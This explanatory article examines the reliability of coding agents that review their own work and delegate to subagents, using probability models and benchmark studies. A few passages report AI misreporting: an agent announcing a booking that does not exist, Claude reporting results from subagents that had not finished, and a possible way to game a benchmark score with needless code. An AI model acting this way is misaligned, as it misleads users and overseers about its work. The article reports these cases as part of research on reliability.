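# Self-critique and subagents in coding agents: how reliable are long runs?

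## How coding agents check their own work and delegate it

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code and runs commands in a loop until it reports that the task is done. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, memory and rules, and runs the commands it writes. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Kimi Code from the Chinese company Moonshot AI are three well-known harnesses.

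Coding agents now do two jobs that people used to do, self-review and delegation. In self-review, an agent inspects its own code for faults and may then repair them. In delegation, the main agent, which holds the user's task, gives part of it to a subagent, a second agent with its own conversation that reports back when it has finished. Vendors recommend both practices, but it is harder to say whether they make an agent reliable over a long run, meaning several hours of work without a person or a chain of changes that each build on the last.

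In late 2026, agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Anthropic finds in its research on how people use Claude Code that Claude is handling more complex and more valuable tasks. Many users leave such runs unattended. Someone who is away for eight hours cannot catch a mistake in the second hour, so the agent has to do or arrange any checking during that time.

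### One run, from request to "done"

Suppose a user asks an agent to add discount codes to an online shop. The harness sends the model a prompt containing its standing instructions, a list of tools and the request. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains that in Codex the model then replies with either a tool call, such as a command to list some files, or a message to the user. After a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. So the agent opens the pricing code, writes a change, runs the shop's tests, sees one fail, edits again and reruns them. If the user or the instructions call for it, the agent may also reread everything it has changed. If it notices that expired codes still work, it adds the missing condition and runs the tests again. The turn ends when the model writes a message instead of a tool call.

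Under that stopping rule, a run ends when the model writes a message, whatever the state of the code, and the message may be wrong. This is why Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the transcript of a run from its outcome. A flight-booking agent can end a run by writing "Your flight has been booked" when the booking database holds no reservation.

Some general accounts of agents include a check at every step. Xu (2026), in *AI Agent Systems*, defines an agent by five components: a model, a memory, tools, verifiers and an environment. The model proposes an action, and the system acts only after the verifiers accept it. The closest equivalent in Bolin's account of Codex is the permission and sandbox rules, which limit what a command can access but don't check whether the code calculates a discount correctly.

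Each tool call in a long run lengthens the prompt, but a model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, called its context. Bolin points out that an agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one turn and exhaust its context. Codex handles this with compaction. Once the conversation passes a set length, the harness replaces it with a much shorter summary, and the agent continues from there. By the sixth hour, an agent may therefore be reviewing code with only a summary of the reasons for it. A user can also start a fresh session, which is an empty conversation on existing code, and the agent then has to recover those reasons from the files.

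### Three ways to check code

The easiest check is to have the model reread the code. A user can ask for this in a sentence, and *Reviewing and testing code*, a guide from the AI code editor company Cursor, also describes a button that starts a dedicated line-by-line review of the proposed edits. Cursor says this is similar to asking by hand, but with a more carefully structured prompt. In both cases, the model that wrote the code also reviews it, so if it misread the request while writing, it can misread it again while reviewing. Cursor warns that such code "can look correct but be subtly wrong".

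Running the code gives the agent an outside signal, which is evidence about the code that does not come from the model's own judgement. Compiler errors and failing tests are examples. A failing test on an old feature reveals a regression, a new fault in something that worked before. The signal is especially rich when the agent has a reference program, a working program whose behaviour it must reproduce, because it can give both programs the same input and compare their outputs.

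When an agent writes its own tests, running them shows whether the code passes, but the model has decided what they check. Cursor lists tests that pass but check the wrong behaviour as a common failure. Researchers therefore usually score an agent with tests that it cannot see.

The remaining option is to have a separate agent inspect the work. A reviewer that starts with an empty conversation has the advantage of not being influenced by hours of earlier work on a design. Whether it supplies an outside signal depends on its tools. One sample reviewer in Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* can only read and search files, and by default it runs on the same model as the main agent, so it gives a second opinion from the same source. With permission to run commands, it can report test results instead.

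The same difference between outside signals and model judgement appears in larger arrangements of agents. Anthropic's *Orchestrate subagents at scale with dynamic workflows* includes a sample request to run a type checker and keep fixing the errors until the check passes or two rounds in a row make no progress. The type checker is an outside signal that helps determine when the work stops. The same page recommends having independent agents challenge each other's findings before anyone reports them, which relies entirely on model judgement unless one of the agents runs something, such as a test.

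### How a main agent starts a subagent

In Claude Code, according to Anthropic, the main agent delegates a subtask by writing a brief that summarizes it, and the subagent works from that brief in a fresh context. The subagent does not receive the earlier conversation or the files the main agent has already read. Most subagents do receive the project's standing instructions and a snapshot of the repository's status from the start of the session. Anything else, such as a decision the user made an hour ago, has to be in the brief. The exception is a fork, a subagent that inherits the whole conversation so far.

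Sharing files is separate from sharing a conversation. By default, the subagent starts in the main agent's working directory, so both can edit the same files. The user can instead give it an isolated copy of the repository, which stops agents from overwriting one another's changes, but someone then has to merge the copies. Claude Code by default makes this copy from the project's default branch, not from the current state of the main agent's session, so a subagent may start without the changes it is supposed to build on or review.

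The main agent sees only the report that the subagent sends back when it finishes. According to Moonshot AI's *Agents and subagents*, Kimi Code also keeps the subagent's intermediate reasoning and tool calls out of the main agent's context. This is largely meant to stop test logs and search results from crowding out the requirements. The programmer Simon Willison thinks this is the main value of subagents, and that the main agent is perfectly capable of reviewing its own output as long as it has tokens to spare. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and the unit of cost. But because the main agent sees only the report, it has to trust it unless it opens the files or reruns the tests.

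The main agent also has to merge the work, reconcile the parts where they meet, and test the whole. OpenAI's *Subagents* recommends using parallel agents first for tasks that are mostly reading, such as exploring code or sorting through test failures, and urges more care when several agents write code at once.

Claude Code now runs subagents in the background by default, so the main agent keeps working while they run. Anthropic acknowledges that before version 2.1.211, Claude sometimes reported results for a background subagent that had not finished.

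### Fixed roles and delegation during the run

Earlier systems divided the work in advance. ChatDev and MetaGPT assigned specialised roles within a set development process, and CodeR followed a predefined graph of tasks. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel*, contrast these with what they call dynamic concurrency, where the main agent decides during the run whether to start subagents, when, and for what. The designer of a fixed scheme must predict how a task will split, which often becomes clear only once the work has started. Leaving the decision to the main agent avoids this problem but makes the quality of the plan depend on the model.

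The three products go about it differently:

- **Codex** hands out assignments one at a time. The main agent gets control back immediately, continues its own work and exchanges messages with its subagents. On a user's own machine, OpenAI explains, Codex delegates when the user asks or when the project's instructions call for it.
- **Claude Code** writes a script that starts the subagents, waits for them and passes results along, for dozens to hundreds of agents in a run. Once the script is running, it determines what happens next. Anthropic released this feature in late May 2026, going by the date of Anthropic's *A harness for every task* (2026).
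- **Kimi Code** fills one prompt template from a list of items and launches a subagent for each. Moonshot AI's *Built-in Tools* gives a ceiling of 128 subagents. The main agent waits for all of them and gets one combined report. The user has to switch this mode on.

These designs lead to differences in when subagents run. Li and colleagues ran all three agents on 354 tasks with configurations they chose in July 2026. In runs that used subagents, Codex with GPT-5.4 started the first one at a median of 4.0% of the way through, compared with 22.1% for Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 and 26.0% for Kimi Code with Kimi K3, because a script or a batch takes planning before any subagent can launch. Codex's subagents also finished earlier, at a median of 83.3% of the way through, which left the main agent time at the end for its own checking. In Claude Code, the last subagent typically ran until the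 end of the run.

In one run from the study, Kimi Code had 40 minutes to rebuild seqtk, a command-line tool for processing biological sequences, with the original available as a reference program. The main agent wrote the common code first. At 17.5 minutes it assigned 22 commands to 20 subagents, each with its own source files and an instruction to compare its output with the original's. All 20 started within 11 seconds. The main agent then waited for the whole batch, assuming the subagents had Kimi Code's default limit of two hours. Two reported back in time. The deadline cut off the other 18, five of which had already written their files. The main agent never reached the integration and final tests it had planned. The program compiled but lacked several commands, and it passed 92 of 440 tests.

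The brief, the division of files and the checks against the original were sensible, but the plan failed because of a wrong belief about time. The run counts differently under the two usual scores. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which all required tests pass, so seqtk counts as a failure. The test pass rate averages the share of tests passed on each task, which was 21% for seqtk.

### Reliability and capability

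An agent is capable of a task if it can do it, and reliable if it does it every time. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, and the chance that all *k* succeed is *p*^*k*. An agent that succeeds on 80% of attempts therefore has a 99.97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts, but a 33% chance of succeeding all five times.

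Both numbers describe the same agent, and which one matters depends on how a developer uses it. The 99.97% figure applies when the developer can generate five candidate fixes, test them and keep one that works. If the developer leaves the agent to make five changes in sequence, the chance of success is much closer to 33%, because a fault in an early change can remain in the code when the later ones are made.

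The measured gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding every time is wide. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026) reports 20 attempts at each of 507 business tasks, which are office workflows rather than programming. Kimi K3 succeeded at least once on 93.89% of them, but its estimated rate of succeeding 20 times out of 20 was 17.60%. The highest such rate was Claude Opus 5's, at 47.53%. *SWE Atlas* (2026) tested coding agents with three attempts per task, and scores for succeeding all three times were typically one-half to one-third of those for succeeding at least once.

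The formulas need care when applied to a whole benchmark, because *p* varies from task to task. GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 58.31% of single attempts at the business tasks. If it had that same chance on every task, it would succeed 20 times in a row only about 0.002% of the time (0.5831²⁰). The actual estimate was 46.89%, which is possible only if the agent is close to certain to succeed on roughly half the tasks and usually fails on the others. This is fairly good news for anyone who wants to leave a run unattended, provided they can tell which kind of task they have.

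In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) divide reliability into consistency across repeated runs, robustness to faults and rewording, predictability (whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how much harm its failures do). Their consistency score for a single task is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the agent's success rate. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, so consistency is useful only if the agent is also capable. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, they found that reliability had improved only slightly over 24 months of releases, while accuracy rose faster. Self-review should help most with predictability, since an agent that can recognise its own faulty work can either fix it or report it.

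### What each kind of evidence can settle

We can use probability theory to calculate what checking and delegation would achieve under stated assumptions, such as that a reviewer's errors are independent of the author's, but not to determine whether those assumptions hold for a given model.

Controlled experiments can show whether self-review or subagents help, at least for the models tested, by running the same tasks with and without them. Li and colleagues ran each task once per product in each mode, 2,124 runs in all. That supports conclusions about averages, but a difference on a single task could be luck. Delegation also uses more tokens, so a fair test of its value compares setups that have each spent the same amount of money or tokens. Benchmarks of long work extend these experiments to many hours or many successive changes, but only for tasks whose results someone can score.

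Transcript studies can show how a run went wrong and identify the step where the plan failed, as with the two-hour wait in the seqtk run, but they are less able to show whether a different plan would have worked. In the study of the three products, two people independently labelled each run with subagents alongside the same agent's run without them. Audits compare an agent's closing report with the code to test how far users can trust a claim that the work is done. Only records from real projects cover real users and requirements that change midway, but they seldom include a comparison run, and the people who publish them choose which projects to write about.

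## What probability theory predicts about checking and delegation

The formula *p*^*k* for succeeding every time also gives the simplest estimate for a long run, if we treat the run as *k* independent steps that must all succeed. If each step has a 99% chance of success, an agent completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time.

A check helps by lowering the error rate per step. If the agent errs at rate *e*, and the check finds and repairs a share *d* of those errors before they affect the next step, the remaining rate is *e*(1 − *d*). With *e* = 1%, the chances of an error-free run are:

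| Share of errors the check removes | Remaining error rate per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 37% | 0.004% |
| Half | 0.5% | 61% | 0.7% |
| Nine tenths | 0.1% | 90% | 37% |

The best of these checks raises the chance of success over 100 steps from 37% to 90%, but over 1,000 steps the chance is again only 37%. In general, a check that removes a fraction *d* of errors lets the agent take about 1/(1 − *d*) times as many steps with the same chance of failure.

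The software trainer Jason Gorman makes a similar calculation in *The Wall Confronting Reliable Coding Agent Autonomy* (2026) and notes that 99.9% reliability per step is already better than most human development teams have ever managed. He suspects that checks good enough to go much further would cost more than the longer runs are worth. He bases this judgement on experience with high-integrity software and has no cost data for coding agents.

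### METR's time horizons

Data from METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, allow a rough test of the chain calculation. METR records how long skilled people need for each task in a set, then fits a curve of an agent's success rate against that time. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve shows it succeeding half the time. An agent that makes a mistake and then fixes it still succeeds, as *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) points out, so the horizon reflects only the errors that remain after the agent's own checking.

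Toby Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that a constant failure rate fits METR's original data about as well as METR's own curve. In this model, an agent has the same chance of failing permanently for each minute that a person would need to do the task. Each agent therefore has a half-life. If it completes half of all one-hour tasks, it completes a quarter of two-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon about a seventh, and the 99% horizon about a seventieth.

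METR first measured a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in those data, so the ratio was about a quarter. In March 2026, METR put the same model's horizons at about 55 and 20 minutes, which makes the ratio slightly above a third. The predicted ratio lies between these two, so the data are too noisy to reject the prediction on this point.

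Ord has since changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he accepts an analysis by Gus Hamilton that lets the failure rate change over the course of a task. In the best fit, the rate fell for every model. It fell faster still for people, which would give them an advantage over agents on very long tasks even if both had the same 50% horizon. More important for unattended runs, the data are too limited to estimate high reliability well, since two curves that fit almost equally well give 99% horizons that differ by a factor of 20.

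The measured failure rate can fall with task length even if no single run gets safer as it goes on. Suppose half of all tasks are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of ten hours. The agent completes 72% of one-hour tasks. If the same failure rate applied to longer tasks, it would complete 7% of eight-hour tasks, but it completes 29%, nearly all of them easy ones. The failure rate seems to fall with length although it is constant within every task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the kind of horizon curve METR fits can never rule out a failure rate that rises within each task.

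### When the same steps get harder

Applying an error rate from short tasks to a long run assumes that a step is equally hard in both. Zhao tested this with chains of small sums in which each step used the previous result. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, got the first 24 steps right in 87% of runs when the task was 24 steps long, but in 72% when the same steps began a 48-step task. For gpt-oss-20b, another open model, accuracy on the first 48 steps fell by 31.5 percentage points when the task grew from 48 to 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for the largest part of the drop in both models. The size of the effect in current coding agents is unknown, but the chain calculation would have been too optimistic for these two models.

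Errors can also cause further errors. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, found that models made more mistakes once their own earlier mistakes were in the context. Prompting them to verify their work did not completely eliminate the effect. Showing Gemma3 12B only its most recent turns helped considerably, but that works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns.

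The effect depends on the kind of model. *The Ineliminable Anchor* reports that, in the same line of experiments, error rates rose in models that answered directly, while Qwen3 stayed relatively stable through 100 turns when it reasoned before answering. Where the effect occurs, it is a reason to use fresh sessions and subagents, even though they lose earlier decisions along with the old mistakes.

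### Repeated self-review as a two-state process

So far the check has only removed errors. A real reviewer also edits code that was right, and may break it. Suppose that the code is either right or wrong, and that *q*(*t*) is the probability that it is right after *t* rounds of self-review. Each round repairs wrong code with probability *a* and breaks right code with probability *b*. After the next round, the code is right if it was right and the review left it intact, or if it was wrong and the review repaired it:

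*q*(*t* + 1) = *q*(*t*)(1 − *b*) + (1 − *q*(*t*))*a*

The probability stops changing when repairs and breakages balance, which happens when (1 − *q*)*a* = *qb*. Solving for *q* gives the limit *a*/(*a* + *b*). Each round multiplies the distance from that limit by 1 − *a* − *b*, so after enough rounds the starting probability hardly matters.

If each round of review fixes a wrong draft with probability *a* = 0.3 and breaks a right one with probability *b* = 0.1, accuracy moves toward a limit of 75%. An agent whose first drafts are right 60% of the time improves to 66%, 70% and 72% over three rounds. With the same reviewer, an agent that starts at 85% falls to 81%, 79% and 77%.

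Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction*, derived this process for language models and tested it. They measured the two rates in a single round, used them to predict accuracy in later rounds, and compared the predictions with five actual rounds. Predicted and actual accuracy matched closely across eight models, including GPT-4 Turbo and Llama3-8B, and eight datasets, one of them made up of short programming problems. In each round the model saw only its latest answer. The formula assumes that earlier rounds have no further effect, so it fits this setup better than it fits a coding agent that keeps its whole conversation in context.

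A round of review improves the work only if *a*/*b* is greater than *q*/(1 − *q*). Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that the repair rate must be more than three times the breakage rate when 75% of the work is already right, and more than 19 times when 95% is right. At 95%, a reviewer that breaks more than one in 19 correct pieces does net harm even if it repairs every fault. Weak models can break work at that rate. When Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own short programs that already passed their tests, it broke 28, or about one in 13.

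In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) studied 29 open models that revised their answers with no outside help. On school mathematics, Llama-3.1-8B corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones. On yes-or-no questions about a text, Llama-3.1-70B also corrected 35% but spoiled only 5%. Yet the 8B model gained 25.5 percentage points and the 70B model lost 1.1, because the 8B model started with 17% of its answers right and the 70B model with 89%. The change in score alone would therefore make the 70B model look like the worse reviser, even though it spoiled a smaller share of its right answers.

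An outside signal can change this limit. If the agent has a perfect test for whether its code is right, it stops once the code passes, so *b* becomes zero and the limit is 100% for any repair rate above zero. Reitich reanalyses a 2024 experiment by Huang and colleagues that tried self-correction with and without an outside signal. GPT-4 initially got 191 of 200 mathematics problems right. After one round of unaided self-correction, it had 183 right. When the procedure used the answer key to identify correct answers and leave them unchanged, it had 195 right. Software projects have no answer key, and their tests cover only some of the required behaviour, so the tests reduce *b* but not to zero.

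### False alarms

When faults are rare, most of a reviewer's warnings will be wrong. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 changes, 50 of them faulty, and the reviewer flags 60% of the faulty changes and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 30 faulty changes and 95 sound ones, so only 24% of its 125 warnings are right, and it misses 20 faulty changes.

The damage depends on what the agent does with the flags. If it edits all 125 changes, repairs four fifths of the real faults, and breaks one fifth of the sound changes it edits, it repairs 24 and breaks 19. This raises the number of sound changes from 950 to 955. In the two-state process, *a* is 0.48 and *b* is 0.02, so even endless review would only bring the share of sound changes to 96%.

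The same reviewer becomes less useful as the author improves. With 10 faulty changes in 1,000 instead of 50, it flags six real faults and 99 sound changes, so only 6% of its flags are correct. An agent can limit the harm by editing only when it can demonstrate the fault, for example with an input that makes the program fail. This lowers *b* sharply but leaves unfixed any faults that the agent suspects and can't reproduce.

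### Splitting the work

If a main agent divides a job into 20 parts that must all work, and each subagent succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 36% of the time. For the whole job to succeed 90% of the time, each part would need to succeed 99.5% of the time. A single agent that did the same 20 parts at 95% each would also succeed 36% of the time, so splitting the job doesn't by itself lower the odds. Delegation improves the odds only if it makes the individual parts more reliable, perhaps because each subagent has less text to keep track of. It lowers the odds if the main agent's instructions leave out something a subagent needs.

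The parts must also fit together. Frederick Brooks observed in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that *n* workers who must all coordinate with one another form *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 3 workers form 3 pairs and 20 form 190. If each of the 190 pairs has a 0.1% chance of a mismatch, such as two different formats for the same data, 17% of jobs will contain at least one mismatch.

Routing all messages through the main agent reduces 190 possible conversations to 20, but the parts themselves still have to agree.

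A report from another agent can also make answers worse. Reitich gave one model's worked solutions to 500 arithmetic problems to a second model before it solved them. With solutions from Llama 3.2, the weaker model Mistral improved from 35% to 85%. With solutions from Mistral, Llama 3.2 fell from 84% to 67%, because it corrected 32 wrong answers but got 114 problems wrong that it had previously solved. A main agent that delegates to a cheaper model and accepts its answers takes a similar risk.

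### Repeating the work and voting

Agents can also attempt the same part several times and take a majority vote. If three independent attempts each succeed 90% of the time, at least two succeed with probability 0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1, or 97%, so the vote cuts the failure rate from 10% to under 3%.

That gain depends on the attempts failing on different tasks. If a shared blind spot makes all three fail on 5% of tasks, and their other failures are independent, the vote succeeds 94% of the time. If they share all their failures, the vote succeeds 90% of the time, the same as a single attempt, but costs three times as much.

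Software engineers hoped for the larger gain long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority's output. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether such programs fail independently. They had students at two universities write 27 programs from one specification for a simplified missile-defence problem, then ran each program on a million inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than expected if failures were independent. Students working separately tended to make mistakes on the same difficult cases.

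Language models have more in common than those students did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) examined the questions that pairs of models both got wrong. Two related Llama models gave the same wrong answer to 97% of these questions. A Google model and one from the company Writer did so on more than 99% of theirs, although they have no publicly known connection. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors. A wrong answer can win a majority vote only if most attempts agree on it, so this kind of agreement makes voting less reliable.

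These results come from question answering, and the overlap may be larger or smaller for code. But they weaken the case for treating a reviewer as independent just because it has a fresh context, or even runs on another company's model.

### A million steps without an error

Voting can still be very effective under the right conditions. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. An agent that makes one error per thousand moves has practically no chance of finishing without a mistake.

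Each call to GPT-4.1 mini, a small and cheap model, handled only one move. It received the strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and had to return the next move and the new position. For each move, the system kept sampling answers until one was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded answers that were too long or in the wrong format, because in earlier trials such answers had often come from confused reasoning. The system finished the puzzle without an error.

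The mathematics explains why so few votes are enough. If the correct answer has probability *p* and a single wrong answer has the rest, the correct one is first to lead by *k* votes with probability

*p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*)

With *p* = 0.999 and *k* = 3, the error rate per move falls from one in a thousand to about one in a billion, and a run solves the whole puzzle 99.9% of the time. Requiring a lead of one more vote divides the error rate by about a thousand, so *k* needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

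Even here the errors were not fully independent. The first two votes were both wrong on more moves than chance would produce, and one move took 18 rounds of voting. Discarding malformed answers reduced these shared errors. By contrast, Sinha and colleagues found only a minimal gain from voting in their test with Gemma3 12B. One likely reason is that the models in their experiments had their earlier mistakes in context, which gave the votes a shared cause of error, whereas each call in the puzzle started without such a history.

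Few steps in software development are like these. In the puzzle, the strategy determines exactly one correct next move, so the system can count votes by checking whether answers are identical. Two correct implementations of a discount code will almost never be identical, so someone has to run them on well-chosen inputs to find out whether they behave alike. The next call in the puzzle also needs only the position of 20 disks, which fits in a line of text, whereas the state of a software project includes thousands of lines of code and the reasons behind them.

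Meyerson and colleagues also knew the correct move at every step in advance, so they could measure the error rate on a sample and choose *k* before the full run. They supplied the plan themselves to test execution separately from planning, but in software much of the work is finding out what the steps are.

Under the paper's assumptions, the cost of voting grows exponentially with the number of steps assigned to each call, because a long answer is rarely right in every detail. A subagent that writes a whole module makes hundreds of small decisions, so its task is much closer to the expensive end of this range than to a single move in the puzzle.

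### Where real code breaks the assumptions

Variation between tasks can help an agent, as the repeated runs of business tasks showed. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes 37% of its 100-step runs without an error. If it instead makes no errors on half of its projects and gets 98% of steps right on the other half, its average is still 99%, but it completes 57% of those runs without an error.

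Variation between tasks makes repeated self-review less effective. If half of all faults have a 60% chance of being repaired in each round and the other half are never repaired, the first round repairs 30%, as in the earlier example. If every round repaired 30% of the remaining faults, 34% would be left after three rounds. With this variation, 53% would be left, even if review introduced no new faults.

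In programming experiments, too, review mostly rescued tasks that the model could already solve some of the time. *Rapid Fixes, Gradual Failures* gave GPT-4, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to ten attempts to repair their own programs, and 53% of the total improvement came from the first repair. In 38% to 49% of the cases that never recovered, the model produced the same wrong program all ten times. A failed program was 36 times as likely to recover if another first attempt at the same task had passed.

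Rates measured on one mix of tasks also don't carry over to another. Reitich measured two successive operations on synthetic mathematics problems, combined their rates, and predicted the final accuracy on new problems. For one group of problems, the prediction was 12 percentage points too high, but only about 2 points too high when it used rates specific to that group. A project's mix of tasks changes similarly when it moves from routine fixes to a redesign.

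A program can contain several faults at once, and some do no harm until a later change depends on the faulty part. If each round of review removes 30% of the faults and adds 0.3 new ones on average, the program settles at an average of one fault, where removals and additions balance. Further rounds keep replacing old faults with new ones, including in features that users already rely on.

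## Experiments on agents reviewing their own code

In 2023, researchers began to measure how often self-review fixes faulty code and how often it breaks correct code. The models they tested are now far out of date.

### The first experiments, and what training changed

In *Reflexion* (2023), Noah Shinn and colleagues had a model write a short comment on why an attempt had failed, then try again with that comment in its context. The method scored 91% on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, compared with 80% for GPT-4 alone. Reflexion also ran tests on each attempt, so the model had test results to work from as well as its own comments.

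Later that year, in the work that Reitich reanalysed, Jie Huang and colleagues removed the signal and accuracy fell. They also pointed out that some earlier successes had depended on using the answer key to decide when the model should stop.

Theo Olausson and colleagues (2023) studied how well Code Llama, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 repair code. According to the summary in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), models gained only modestly from repairing their own programs because they were poor at working out what was wrong with them. The gains were larger when a stronger model repaired a weaker one's programs, and human debugging worked much better than the models' own feedback.

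Developers then began to train models for these skills directly. In 2024, Aviral Kumar and colleagues at Google DeepMind used reinforcement learning to reward Gemini models for second attempts that improved on the first. Before training, second attempts at mathematics problems were worse than first attempts, and afterwards they were better. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark, the gain from a second attempt grew by about nine percentage points. That year, OpenAI also trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to criticise code, partly using programs into which people had inserted bugs. It caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist.

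So the 2023 finding that models cannot correct themselves unaided does not hold for current models. But the programs in these experiments were short, and the tests covered what the task had asked for. In a real project, an agent can do exactly what the user asked and still leave a fault that no one has mentioned.

### Faults that surfaced months later

A contributor to Pytest, a tool for testing Python programs, changed how it recognises virtual environments, the folders where Python projects keep their installed packages. The change passed its tests and a human review. Twenty-three days later, users reported that Pytest was collecting test files from inside installed packages, because environments made with the conda tool lacked the marker file that the new code looked for. A second change fixed the problem two days after the reports.

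Patel, Liao and colleagues turned 212 such pairs of changes into a benchmark, Foresight-SWE, in *Do Coding Agents Catch Their Own Bugs?* (November 2026). The agent gets the first change as its task and is not told about the second. Hidden tests from the first change check whether the agent did what was asked, and those from the second check whether its version has the same fault.

The pairs come from pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers review before accepting. The search began with 11,609 candidate pairs from 35 open-source projects. In some cases, a maintainer had written that a fault was "broken by" a particular earlier request. For more than 90% of the pairs, the researchers instead identified the earlier change with SZZ, an algorithm that finds which change last touched the lines a fix deleted or rewrote.

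The last change to touch a line is often not the one that broke it. For bugs where maintainers had identified the change responsible, the SZZ algorithm chose the wrong earlier change in 34% of the cases where it chose one. A panel of two language models that vetted its choices reduced this to about 8%.

After this vetting, 2,262 pairs remained. The researchers rebuilt each project as it stood before and after both changes, and kept a pair only if the tests for the later fix failed on the code as it stood after the first change, which left 815 pairs. A language model then wrote a task description for each first change, and the researchers discarded descriptions that were unclear, dictated the flawed solution or revealed the later fault. They drew the 212 tasks from the remaining 492. The median time between the two changes in a pair is 88 days.

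Eleven models attempted the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna ran in Codex, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code, and six open models from the Qwen, DeepSeek and GLM families in a simple harness called mini-SWE-agent. On average, they resolved 60.7% of the original tasks, but they both resolved the task and avoided the later defect in only 14.8% of cases. Claude Opus 5 did both most often, in 52 of 212 tasks. It solved 165 of the original tasks, so about two thirds of its solutions contained the defect or part of it. Qwen3.8 Flash Next solved the most original tasks, 195, and avoided the defect in 44 of them.

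All eleven missed one fault. The task was to change the order of operations in a library that builds Python classes from lists of fields. Users can supply a function that processes the fields, and many supply one that returns a generator, which produces its values one at a time and can be read only once. After the reordering, the library read the result twice, and the second read returned nothing. The maintainers fixed this with one line that stores the generator's values in a tuple, a fixed list that can be read repeatedly. Every one of these models can write that line, but to see that it's needed, an agent has to ask what users pass in, which wasn't in the task description.

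### Finding the fault or fixing it

Patel and colleagues tested this explanation by giving five of the models the second task on its own. Each model started from the maintainers' code as it stood just before the fix, with a description of the defect. On average, they repaired 91.2% of the defects, compared with their average of 19.9% on the combined measure.

The two figures are not quite comparable, because the combined measure also requires the agent to solve the original task, and because the agents in the second experiment repaired the maintainers' code instead of their own. A third measure, the anticipation score, removes the first difference. It is the average share of the later fix's tests that an agent's patch passes, whether or not the patch solves the original task, and it was 27.6% for these five models. Unlike the 91.2%, this score gives credit for partial success, so comparing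 the two if anything understates the gap. The models seldom notice the fault by themselves, though they can usually write the repair once someone has described it.

Qwen3.5-27B had an anticipation score of 26.0%, close to those of the much stronger models, although it solved only 18.4% of the original tasks. This is probably because an agent that fails to make a change also doesn't introduce the fault that came with it.

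Defects that were harder to fix were also harder to foresee. The average on the combined measure was 18.3% for defects a developer could fix within 15 minutes and 2.1% for those needing more than an hour. It was also higher for defects that raise an error (18.5%) than for those that silently give a wrong result (12.5%).

Foresight-SWE counts only defects that people later found, fixed and covered with a test. An agent's score stays the same if it avoids a fault that the maintainers never noticed, or introduces a new one that no test covers. Needless defensive code isn't penalized either, so an agent could raise its score by guarding against every input it can think of. In a long run, the agent would then have to build all its later changes on that extra code.

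### What self-review gained and what it broke

The same study tried two remedies on three models. One was a warning at the start to think about cases the description might not cover. The other was self-review, in which the agent ran the harness's own review command after submitting its patch and fixed whatever it found. The table converts the published percentages into tasks out of 212.

| Model | Setting | Original task solved | Solved and later defect avoided |
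|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No extra step | 179 | 39 |
| | Warning | 175 | 67 |
| | Self-review | 148 | 51 |
| | Both | 149 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 5 | No extra step | 165 | 52 |
| | Warning | 160 | 69 |
| | Self-review | 145 | 76 |
| | Both | 137 | 76 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No extra step | 127 | 36 |
| | Warning | 95 | 29 |
| | Self-review | 121 | 39 |
| | Both | 90 | 30 |

With self-review, Claude Opus 5 solved 24 more tasks on the combined measure but 20 fewer of the original tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol gained 12 and lost 31. Sonnet 5 gained three and lost six, which could easily be chance. These are net changes, so review may have broken more working solutions than the losses show. It broke at least 12% of Opus 5's and at least 17% of Sol's. In the two-state model, a breakage rate of that size does serious damage when most of the work is already right.

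Review may still be worthwhile for Opus 5, even though outright failures rose from 47 to 67. The number of patches that solved the task but failed at least one test for the later defect fell from 113 to 69. Those defects typically took months to show up, whereas people tend to notice quickly, in testing or on first use, when a feature doesn't do what the user asked. The warning alone worked better for Sol, which gained 28 tasks and lost four.

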